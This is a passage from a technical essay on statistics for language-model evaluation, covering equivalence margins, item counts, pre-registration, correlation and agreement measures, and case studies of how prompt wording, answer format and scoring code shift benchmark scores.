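A language model doesn't remember earlier runs, so an evaluator can apply the same idea by running the old condition twice. Suppose the result changes between runs on 10% of 1,000 items, with changes in either direction equally likely. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then √(0.10/1,000), or 1 pp, so 95% of the time the scores will differ by less than about 2 pp. The evaluator could adopt ±2 pp as the margin on the grounds that nobody objects when a repeat run moves the score that much.

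*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses a similar approach for data labelling. It tests whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators without changing how much the annotators agree. The margin is a measure of the natural variation among the humans, multiplied by a factor, such as 0.5 or 0.8, that makes the test stricter.

The obvious objection to this margin is that it widens as the test gets noisier. If 40% of the items changed result between runs instead of 10%, the margin in the example would double to about ±4 pp. Still at 10%, but with 100 items instead of 1,000, it would be about ±6 pp. So an evaluator could make equivalence easier to claim by using fewer items or making the model's answers more random. Averaging 25 runs before comparing would instead shrink the margin to a fifth of its size. The wider bounds in the sycophancy audit had the same fault.

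Random variation also cancels out over many runs, but a shift caused by a new harness recurs in every run. A company that tests 50 models with a harness that lowers each model's score by 2 percentage points will underestimate all 50.

This objection is convincing for average scores but not for agreement on items. Two harnesses should not be expected to agree on more items than one harness does with itself, so repeated runs are the natural standard there. For average scores, repeated runs are more useful for tightening a margin chosen on other grounds. At an expected score of 98%, at most about 4% of items can change between runs on average, so two runs on 1,000 items will rarely differ by more than 1.2 pp. A margin of 2 pp would be wider than the variation between runs. At 50%, up to half the items can change on average and two runs may differ by more than 4 pp, so the same margin may be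 narrower than the variation between runs.

### Conventional margins

Some researchers adopt a customary figure. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes 0.01 as typical for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 for effects measured in standard deviations, without giving a reason for either.

Others set the margin at a fraction of the standard deviation. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated sound quality on a five-point scale. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have given a margin of ±0.44 points, but the study used a stricter ±0.25. The 90% interval for the difference between the two systems ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so they counted as equivalent, though they would not have with a margin of ±0.20.

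*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale by noting that it is about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. As it acknowledges, anything equivalent within 3 points is also equivalent within wider margins, so a narrower margin would have been a more informative check.

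Rules of this kind work badly for right-or-wrong items. At a score of p, the standard deviation of a single item's result is √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 pp when the score is 50% and 14 pp when it is 98%. A fifth of that is 10 pp and 2.8 pp respectively, so the rule would let a model's error rate rise from 2% to 4.8%. Still, a researcher can't easily adjust a convention to suit her results.

### A 10-point margin for English and Korean puzzles

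Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) based their equivalence margin on the design of their benchmark, NOLLI, which consists of computer-generated puzzles in English and Korean. For each puzzle type, they adjusted the generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. They allowed deviations of up to 10 percentage points from these targets, and used the same ±10 points as the margin for comparing the two languages.

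Choi and colleagues tested 15 models on eight types of puzzle, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, in English and Korean. The puzzles use the same generator settings in both languages, so only the language of the prompt differs. Each model attempted 2,400 puzzles per language. The comparison leaves out three models that solved less than 3% of the whole benchmark. For the other 12, the score gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All 12 passed the equivalence test, even after correction for multiple tests.

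For three of the puzzle types, the English and Korean versions contained the same puzzles, which allowed a paired comparison on 900 items per model. All 12 models passed again. Four models also showed a statistically significant difference: DeepSeek-V4-Flash (4.8 pp better in English), Qwen3.5-27B (3.3 pp), Gemini 3.1 (2.4 pp) and EXAONE-4.0 (3.2 pp better in Korean). Their p-values, between 0.01 and 0.04, were uncorrected, and none of the four differences would remain significant after a correction for 12 tests.

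The margin is reasonable for testing whether translation makes puzzles much harder. The benchmark sets difficulty only to within 10 pp, and large effects elsewhere in it are well above that. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.7 pp lower on ciphers that use the components of Korean syllables than on the English ciphers.

For ranking models, 10 pp is far too wide. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by only 3.8 pp on the English puzzles. Three other models even came in the opposite order in the two languages, though sampling error may explain part of this:

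| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.3% | 53.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.3% | 55.4% |

A narrower margin would also have changed the verdicts. Intervals calculated from the published scores on all eight puzzle types show that ten of the 12 models would pass at ±5 pp, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B would not. No model would pass at ±2 pp, because even 2,400 puzzles per language leave an uncertainty of about ±2 pp for most models. Choi and colleagues caution that equivalence within 10 pp does not mean equal accuracy.

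### How many items a margin requires

The number of items depends on the margin Δ and on the share d of items whose result changes between the conditions. Suppose the true average scores are the same, so that changes in the two directions balance out. The standard error of the difference, SE, is then √(d/n) for n items. The equivalence test succeeds if the observed difference is closer to zero than Δ − 1.645 × SE. Because of sampling error, the observed difference varies around zero, and it stays within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For a power of 80%, the evaluator therefore needs

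Δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.28 × SE,

so the margin must be 2.925 standard errors wide. Substituting √(d/n) for SE and solving for n gives

n ≈ 8.56 × d/Δ².

| Changed items | Margin 1 pp | Margin 2 pp | Margin 5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,570 | 640 | 100 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,120 | 4,280 | 680 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. If the two conditions used separate sets of items, the evaluator would have to replace d with 2p(1 − p). At a score of 50%, a 2 pp margin would then require 10,700 items per condition.

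These numbers apply only if the true difference is zero, which is an optimistic assumption. If the new condition lowers the score by 1 pp, the conditions are still equivalent within 2 pp, but the true difference is only 1 pp from the edge of the margin. With 10% changed items, the evaluator then needs about 6,200 items instead of 2,140.

She can estimate d in advance by running the old condition twice, since a new condition will usually change at least as many items as a repeat run does. According to Wang, when two different models are compared, the variance of the paired difference is typically close to p(1 − p), which means that about a quarter of the items change at a score of 50%. Switching prompts on the same model should usually change fewer items.

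If most changes are random, additional runs can partly make up for having few items. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, Wang estimates that a paired difference between two typical models must reach 8 percentage points to be significant, but only 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many answers per item. Averaging narrows the interval in an equivalence test in the same way.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the observed difference is exactly zero, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × √(d/n) to each side, and it fits inside the margin only if

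d < n × (Δ/1.645)².

At a margin of 2 pp, a test with 1,037 items can therefore show equivalence only if fewer than about 15% of the items change result. With 198 items the limit is about 3%, or five items. With 77 items it is about 1%, or less than one item, so the test would need identical results on every item, a case in which the formula is unreliable.

Chang and colleagues planned their questionnaire study with a calculation of this kind. With a margin of 5 points and an assumed standard error of 8 points, they found that they needed at least 80 patients. They had enough patients, but the scale for sexual functioning still failed the equivalence test. Its averages were almost the same, 62.3 on paper and 61.8 on the touch screen. But its scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, and its four questions yielded only 151 pairs of answers out of a possible 396 from 99 patients.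 The 95% interval ran from −5.7 to 9.5 points, so the result was inconclusive.

### An audit of confidence scores

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, the ICML 2026 audit that found truncated word probabilities harmless on multiple-choice questions, also shows how much depends on the number of changes. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With four answer letters, truncation can distort the confidence only by as much as the probability of any letter missing from the list, which is usually tiny. The error barely changed, so a margin of 0.02 was easy to meet.

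*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment. Sneiderman ran four models on his own hardware, which let him retrieve about 99,000 word probabilities at each position, and recalculated the calibration error after cutting the list to various lengths. The error hardly changed as long as the list kept at least five words. His other results suggest that 0.02 is a strict margin. Calibration error ranged from 0.066 to 0.564 across 11 models, and changing the formula that combines several word probabilities into one confidence score shifted it by 0.15 to 0.29.

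The audit's comparisons on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond used a different measure, the Brier score, with a margin of 0.015. The Brier score for a question is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. All three comparisons were inconclusive. Even with no observed difference, 198 questions can only show equivalence within 0.015 if the standard deviation of the per-question changes in score is below about 0.13. If a model is 90% confident in a wrong answer under one condition and 70% confident in it under the other, its score on that question changes by 0.32. The audit treats these results as a measure of its resolution, not as evidence for or against equivalence.

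### Why the margin has to come first

Suppose a new prompt lowers the true score by 3 pp and the standard error is 1 pp. An evaluator who uses a margin of 2 pp will wrongly conclude equivalence less than 1% of the time. If she switches to 5 pp when that fails, she will report equivalence in about 64% of cases. The claim of equivalence within 5 pp is true, but a reader who can only tolerate 2 pp may well miss the change of margin. TOST also no longer guarantees a false claim rate of at most 5% if she chooses the margin using the same data she tests.

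Pre-registration prevents this. The researcher records the margin, the number of items and the analysis before collecting the results, ideally in a dated public record. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* did this separately for each of its six stages, fixing the prompts, code and analysis scripts before any model produced output for that stage. It later made 17 amendments, but documented each one before looking at the relevant results. A researcher who pre-registers can still run the old condition twice to choose a margin, because those runs contain no information about the new condition.

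Researchers can still check how much their conclusion depends on the margin. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tested the hypothesis that some pairs of models are equivalent in the average severity of their outputs and the size of the worst ones, but differ in how quickly extreme outputs become rarer. It fixed its tolerances before any of the main runs of 30,000 prompts, then repeated the analysis with tolerances half and twice as large, and the hypothesis failed at every tolerance.

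A margin fixed in advance can still be a poor one. *The Organization of Inference* recorded its margin of ±10 pp in an internal protocol, but its archived materials give no reason for the figure in terms of costs or statistical power. If its 40 tasks had been right-or-wrong items, the test would have had 80% power only if the result changed on fewer than 5% of them, or at most one task. A short calculation beforehand would have shown that the study was unlikely to establish equivalence.

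## Mean shift, correlation and agreement measure different things

The equivalence tests described so far compare average scores. An evaluator needs other measures to show that the models also keep their ranking or solve the same items. These measures are easy to confuse because many have a best value of 1.

Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% under a first condition. In case A, every model scores 10 percentage points lower under a second condition. In case B, the models score 70, 50, 90, 60 and 80%, respectively, under the second condition.

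| Measure | Case A: all lose 10 pp | Case B: new order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift (second minus first) | −10 pp | 0 pp |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.3 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.3 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 1 | 0.2 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | 0.30 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Limits of agreement | −10 to −10 pp | −37 to 37 pp |

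### Measures for a set of models

The mean shift detects a general rise or fall in scores but misses changes that cancel out. In case B, two models gain 20 pp each and the other three lose a total of 40 pp, so the mean shift is zero.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising or falling straight line. If x and y are a model's scores under the two conditions, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, it is

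r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

In case B, the products in the numerator add up to 300 and each sum of squares is 1,000, so r is 0.3. The formula uses only distances from each condition's average, so a shift that affects all models equally does not change r. A change of scale does not change r either. If the second condition gave 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65%, every gap between models would be half as large, but r would still be 1.

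A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. In case B, six pairs keep their order and four reverse, so tau is 0.2. Neither measure detects a shift, and both treat a swap between two neighbours the same whether the models were 0.1 or 10 pp apart.

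The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between the models. It has six common forms. The "consistency" forms ignore a uniform shift, while the "absolute agreement" forms count it as disagreement. In case B, the observed shift is zero, and the absolute form comes out slightly higher because it corrects for the shift that chance would produce. *Equivalence of electronic and paper administration of patient-reported outcome measures* (Muehlhausen, Doll and colleagues, 2015) calls the ICC the correct measure when both versions use the same scale, and reserves Pearson's r for comparing different kinds of quantity. It also found that some studies didn't report which ICC they had used, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

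*Lin's concordance coefficient* measures how close the pairs of scores are to being identical. It is

2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

In case A, the covariance and both variances are 200, so the coefficient is 400/(200 + 200 + 100), or 0.8. The covariance and variances here use the number of models as the divisor. Some software uses one less, which gives 0.83. The coefficient falls below 1 if there is a shift, a change of scale or scatter, but you can't tell from its value alone which is responsible.

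Bland and Altman's *limits of agreement* express agreement as a range of differences rather than a coefficient. The evaluator calculates each model's score difference between the two conditions, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations from the average difference. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between these limits. The limits are in percentage points, so she can compare them directly with the difference she is willing to tolerate. They don't show whether the models' ranking changed, because that also depends on how far apart the models' scores are.

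### How the choice of models affects a correlation

If each condition independently moves a model's score away from its true ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 pp, the correlation between the two conditions is the variance of the models' abilities divided by that variance plus 25. When the abilities have a standard deviation of 20 pp, the correlation is 400/425, or 0.94. At 5 pp it is 0.5, and at 2 pp it is 0.14. The two conditions typically disagree by the same amount in all three cases, so an evaluator can get a high correlation by including a few very weak models.

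The ICC and Lin's coefficient have the same weakness, because they also depend on how spread out the models' scores are. If the five models in case A had scored 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72% and then lost 10 pp each, Lin's coefficient would be 0.04 instead of 0.8. The limits of agreement would still be −10 to −10 pp.

A correlation is also very uncertain when there are few models. For a Pearson correlation of 0.9 among five models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. With 22 models, the interval would run from 0.77 to 0.96. Rank correlations have the same problem. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 41 of these have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3 with any given ranking. Two unrelated conditions would therefore produce a correlation at least as high as case B's about a third of the time. A correlation of at least 0.9 requires the two rankings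 to be identical or to differ by one swap of adjacent models, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

### Agreement on items

All of these measures use one total score per model, so they don't show which items the model solved. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 items under both conditions, between 0 and 400 item results can change, depending on how much the two sets of 200 failures overlap. If the results under the two conditions were independent, about 320 would change.

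The simplest measure of agreement on items is the share of items whose result changed, (b + c)/n, where b and c again count the items that are right under only one of the two conditions. This share doesn't show the direction of the changes, so evaluators should report b and c separately.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

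When both scores are 80%, unrelated results would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of items. If the results change on 100 of the 1,000 items, observed agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.69. Kappa falls to zero with 320 changes and to −0.25 with 400.

Kappa is useful when one result is much more common than the other, because raw agreement can then be high by chance. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had language models check forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, with a kappa of 0.56. But GPT-4o found only about 11 of the 60 patterns in an average explanation, so a program that always answered "absent" would also agree with it about 82% of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

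The same caution applies to their tests of different prompts. Across six variations, GPT-4o gave the same scores as with the original prompt in 82.0% to 95.3% of cases. The program that always answers "absent" would also reach about 82%. When GPT-4o rated each pattern in a separate request instead of all 60 at once, agreement fell to 59.6%.

Moderate agreement on items can be enough for some purposes. Karvetski and colleagues combined the 60 ratings into one quality score, which correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.51 with GPT-4o's ratings and 0.54 with Gemini's.

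Kappa also depends heavily on the score level. If 2% of items change and both conditions score 50%, kappa is 0.96. If both score 98%, the same share of changes gives a kappa of 0.49. A lower kappa on a second benchmark may therefore mean only that the second benchmark is easier.

### Paraphrased benchmark questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep their scores and ranking when questions are reworded. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered the original and paraphrased versions. For each benchmark, the researchers assembled 1,000 mixed tests by picking one of the six wordings of every question at random. They compared each model's score on the original test with its scores on the mixed ones.

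On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher on the original test than on the mixed tests, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Most models also did better with the original wording on the other five benchmarks. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median score on the mixed tests was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

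The count of models that lost points doesn't measure the size of their losses. A model counted as stable only if its original score fell within the middle half of its 1,000 mixed scores. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, that range is so narrow that even a loss of less than 1 percentage point can put a model outside it.

Tau is high largely because the models' scores vary so widely. Their average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 22 pp. Six models scored about 24%, roughly what guessing would give. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and tau stays above 0.9 as long as no more than 28 pairs reverse. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the order of the top eight could reverse completely and tau would still be 0.9. The result is good evidence that paraphrasing doesn't mix up strong and weak models, but not that it preserves the order of the top models.

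Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original questions of older benchmarks. The number of models that did better on the original wording was higher for older benchmarks, but its correlation with release date was only −0.33 and not significant. With six benchmarks, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.90 to 0.66.

Faulty paraphrases are another possible explanation. If a paraphrase drops a detail needed to answer the question, even capable models will fail it, which lowers scores without changing their ranking much. Accuracy averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This suggests that the paraphrases are about equally hard, but doesn't show that they are as clear as the originals. The researchers plan to check the paraphrases manually.

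In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Qwen 3 family, on paraphrased free-response questions. They turned off random sampling so that changes would come from the wording, not variation between runs. They filtered out paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs of questions.

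On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all 13 models scored lower on average when the problems were paraphrased. Calculated from the published scores, the mean shift is −5.2 pp, the Pearson correlation is 0.996, Lin's coefficient is 0.85 and the limits of agreement are −6.9 to −3.5 pp. Despite the high correlation, the two conditions are not interchangeable, because eight of the 13 models score above 90% on the original wording and none do on the paraphrases.

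Comparing a score from one condition with a score from the other would be just as misleading. On the original wording, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 91.0% and Llama-3.1 8B scored 84.9%. But Qwen-2.5 7B scored 84.8% on the paraphrases, so comparing that score with Llama's score on the original wording would make the models look tied. With a correlation of 0.996, someone who knows the shift could predict one score quite accurately from the other, but the correlation doesn't make the two scores equal.

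The correlation also depends on the weaker models. It is only 0.08 among the five models that scored highest on the original wording, all between 94.0% and 94.9%. Their scores are so close that sampling error could account for their order under either condition.

Faulty paraphrases could explain part of the drop on GSM8K, because the annotators disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of the pairs they checked, and strong and weak models lost suspiciously similar amounts. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which a model's usual result differed from its result on the original wording then fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. So faulty paraphrases may have caused about half the changes for one of the strongest models, but they don't explain the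 changes for weaker ones.

The researchers counted an item as changed if its result on the original wording differed from the majority result across all wordings of the question. The table shows some cases in which the score barely changed. Its figures are calculated from the published rates, and sums may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Benchmark and model | Original score | Majority score | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Changed items |
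|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 82.1% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3 4B | 90.8% | 90.7% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and MATH-500 consists of harder maths problems. Faghih and colleagues report higher mismatch rates for the two factual benchmarks, such as 13.9% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. But those rates also count changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect the score.

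Memorisation alone can't explain these results, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The majority result understates how often a single rewording can change the result. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's majority result differed from its original result on 3.1% of questions, but two randomly chosen wordings of the same question gave different results about 8% of the time.

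### Paper and electronic health questionnaires

Medical researchers often report correlations and mean differences together. Muehlhausen and colleagues reviewed 72 studies, published from 2007 to 2013, that compared versions of health questionnaires on paper, computers, handheld devices, tablets and automated phone lines.

| Measure | Estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All correlations, pooled | 435 | 0.88 |
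| ICCs only, averaged within each study and then pooled | 42 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference in standard deviations, pooled | 307 | 0.037 |
| Mean difference as a share of the scale, average | 355 | 1.8% |

The researchers ignored the sign of each mean difference so that positive and negative ones couldn't cancel out. This makes the small averages more convincing, but the result would look the same whether electronic versions always gave slightly higher scores or sometimes gave higher scores and sometimes lower ones.

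Mean differences and correlations didn't always agree in individual studies. In one study of 314 people, ratings of overall health on paper and on a tablet differed on average by only 1.4% of the scale, but the correlation was 0.75. Conversely, Schulenberg and Yutrzenka list a study of 292 adults in which two versions of an anxiety scale correlated at 0.92, although their means and variances differed by small but statistically significant amounts.

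Factors other than the change of format can also push a correlation below 1. The pooled correlation was 0.90 when people completed both versions within a day and 0.82 when at least 15 days passed, probably because their health changed in the meantime. Only eight of the 72 studies had some people complete the same version twice, which could separate the effect of format from changes over time. Muehlhausen and colleagues note that the analyses in those eight studies generally didn't use this comparison.

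They conclude that minor format changes, such as moving a questionnaire to a screen without altering its content, no longer require a new equivalence study. That is reasonable for clinical trials, which compare group averages, but less reassuring for a doctor who follows one patient. If two versions have the same standard deviation and correlate at 0.88, the differences between a person's two scores have a standard deviation √(2 × (1 − 0.88)), or 0.49, times that of the scores themselves. The limits of agreement are then almost one standard deviation of the scores in each direction, even if the averages are identical. Some of that variation would also occur with two paper forms.

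### Choosing a measure for the question

Evaluators need a rank correlation to find out whether a new condition ranks models in the same order. Kendall's tau is the easiest to interpret, because without ties a value of 0.9 means that 5% of the model pairs reversed. Evaluators should calculate it for the models that someone might choose between, and check whether the score gaps between those models are larger than the sampling error.

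When the question is whether a model passes a threshold, the relevant shift is the one in that model's own score. If an evaluator can run the model under both conditions, a paired comparison with an equivalence margin tests that shift directly. If she has a score only from the new condition, the limits of agreement from similar models give a plausible range for the old score, which a correlation alone cannot provide. On GSM8K, for example, a model that scores 88% on the paraphrases would probably score between 91.5% and 94.9% on the original wording.

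Tracking one model over time also requires the mean shift for that model, since a correlation across models doesn't help with only one. Suppose a release scores 80% in the old harness and the next release scores 84% in a new one. If the new harness adds 5 pp, the next release is actually 1 pp worse. To detect this, the evaluator has to run at least one release in both harnesses on the same items. To learn which tasks the model has gained or lost, she also needs the items that changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail, with a repeat run in the same harness for comparison.

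## Changes of prompt wording and answer format

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Everything in the prompt affects these probabilities, including details a human reader would ignore, such as a colon or a blank line. A new wording or layout can therefore change a score by leading the model to give a different answer, or to give the same answer in a form the scorer doesn't recognise.

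### How small changes affect a score

Separators and spacing affect what text a model is likely to produce next. After "Answer:", an answer is very likely because the training data contain many texts with that layout. An unusual separator is a weaker cue. Many models also treat "A" and " A" (with a leading space) as different tokens, so a scorer that looks up the wrong token's probability will underestimate how strongly the model favours option A.

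The order and labels of the answer options affect a model's score if it favours certain positions or letters. Suppose a model can't solve 40 of 100 items and picks A on all 40. If A is correct on 15 of them, the model gains 15 percentage points by luck. If the evaluator then reshuffles the options and A is correct on only 8, the score falls by 7 percentage points, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

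Many prompts also begin with a few solved examples. They show the model what an answer should look like, which reduces unusable replies. But they can also bias the model, for instance toward answering B if that is the answer to most of the examples.

A scorer can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, or it can let the model write a response and then search the text for an answer. Comparing probabilities always yields one of the options, even when the model would have written something else, while searching the text can miss a correct answer.

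### One benchmark, three scoring programs

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, scored far lower there on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. MMLU has four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an account by the company that ran the ranking, traced the gap to the test code. Three programs were in use, and their prompts were almost identical. One left out the line naming the subject, for example, and added the word "Choices". They differed more in how they obtained the answer:

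- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, a test suite from Stanford, took the model's most probable next token and counted it as right only if it was the correct letter.
- The EleutherAI harness, which the ranking used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
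|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Average of all eight | 42.3% | 42.6% | 40.2% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 8 percentage points higher than Falcon-40B under the original code but 4 points lower under the harness. The average score fell by only 2 points from the original code to the harness because weak models gained while most of the stronger ones lost. Falcon-7B scored no better than guessing when it had to choose a letter, but 35% when the harness compared whole answers. It may have been able to recognise a plausible answer but not match it to its letter.

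Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 pp, so the two were nearly interchangeable. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code. This kind of standardisation makes models comparable with each other, but not with scores from elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a later run that used the same five examples per subject for all models and the same prompts for all except Claude. It then compares the results with developers' published scores.

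### Colons, capitals and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout, whereas the MMLU case changed the scoring and the prompt together. They wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats with the same words but different separators, spaces, capitals and numbering. They then tested LLaMA-2 models, Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

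With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and the worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A search through 320 formats gave GPT-3.5 a median gap of 6.4 points. Single changes could have large effects:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" replaced by spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
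| Two sentences labelled A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row has four possible labels, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% means the format with colons systematically pushed the model towards wrong labels.

The gap between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more of them, so it doesn't measure the mean shift between two formats chosen in advance. Going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks. Most format changes also affected scores much less than the table shows. When Sclar and colleagues changed one detail at a time, 11% of the changes moved the score by at least 5 points if the scorer compared the probabilities of the options, and 24% did if the scorer required the model's text to begin with the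 right answer.

Even so, layout could change which model scored higher, and a layout that suited one model often didn't suit the other. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model would lead by at least 2 points under another. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

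According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both scores and rankings. The paper also cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

### A scorer that looked at one character

A large drop in score can come from the scorer rather than the model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on 500 items from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. The scorer took the first character of each reply as the answer. The models averaged 79.6% with four ordinary prompts, but 14.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The step-by-step replies began with words like "The" or "Let", so the scorer marked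 them wrong whatever answer they reached.

Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies in two ways. A program that searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and letting the model generate one letter raised it to 80.8%. The difference came mainly from Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the first method and 89.6% with the second. Some of its replies repeated the same text until they reached the length limit, and the text search failed on them.

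The first repair changed only the scoring, so the scorer caused nearly all of the drop. The same fault may affect another result in the study, that models with more parameters were no less sensitive to the prompt. Across ten models, the correlation between size and the gap in scores between the best and worst prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 over five benchmarks. The model with the widest gap on ARC-Challenge, 57 percentage points, was a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before it answers, but the scorer still read only the first character of its output. Even with correct scoring, ten models would be too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

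### Does the shift belong to the model or to the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The templates for multiple-choice questions varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer.

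The researchers scored the results in two ways. First, they used each benchmark's conventional method. They compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions, counted overlapping words for NarrativeQA (a test of questions about stories), and checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal for MATH. Second, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a *judge model*, giving it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply to judge whether the reply matched the reference answer.

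On ARC-Challenge, the conventional scores of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 pp. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 pp. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible for 12 scores with such a small standard deviation.) To measure how well the ranking held, Hua and colleagues averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates:

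| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | None available | 0.81 |

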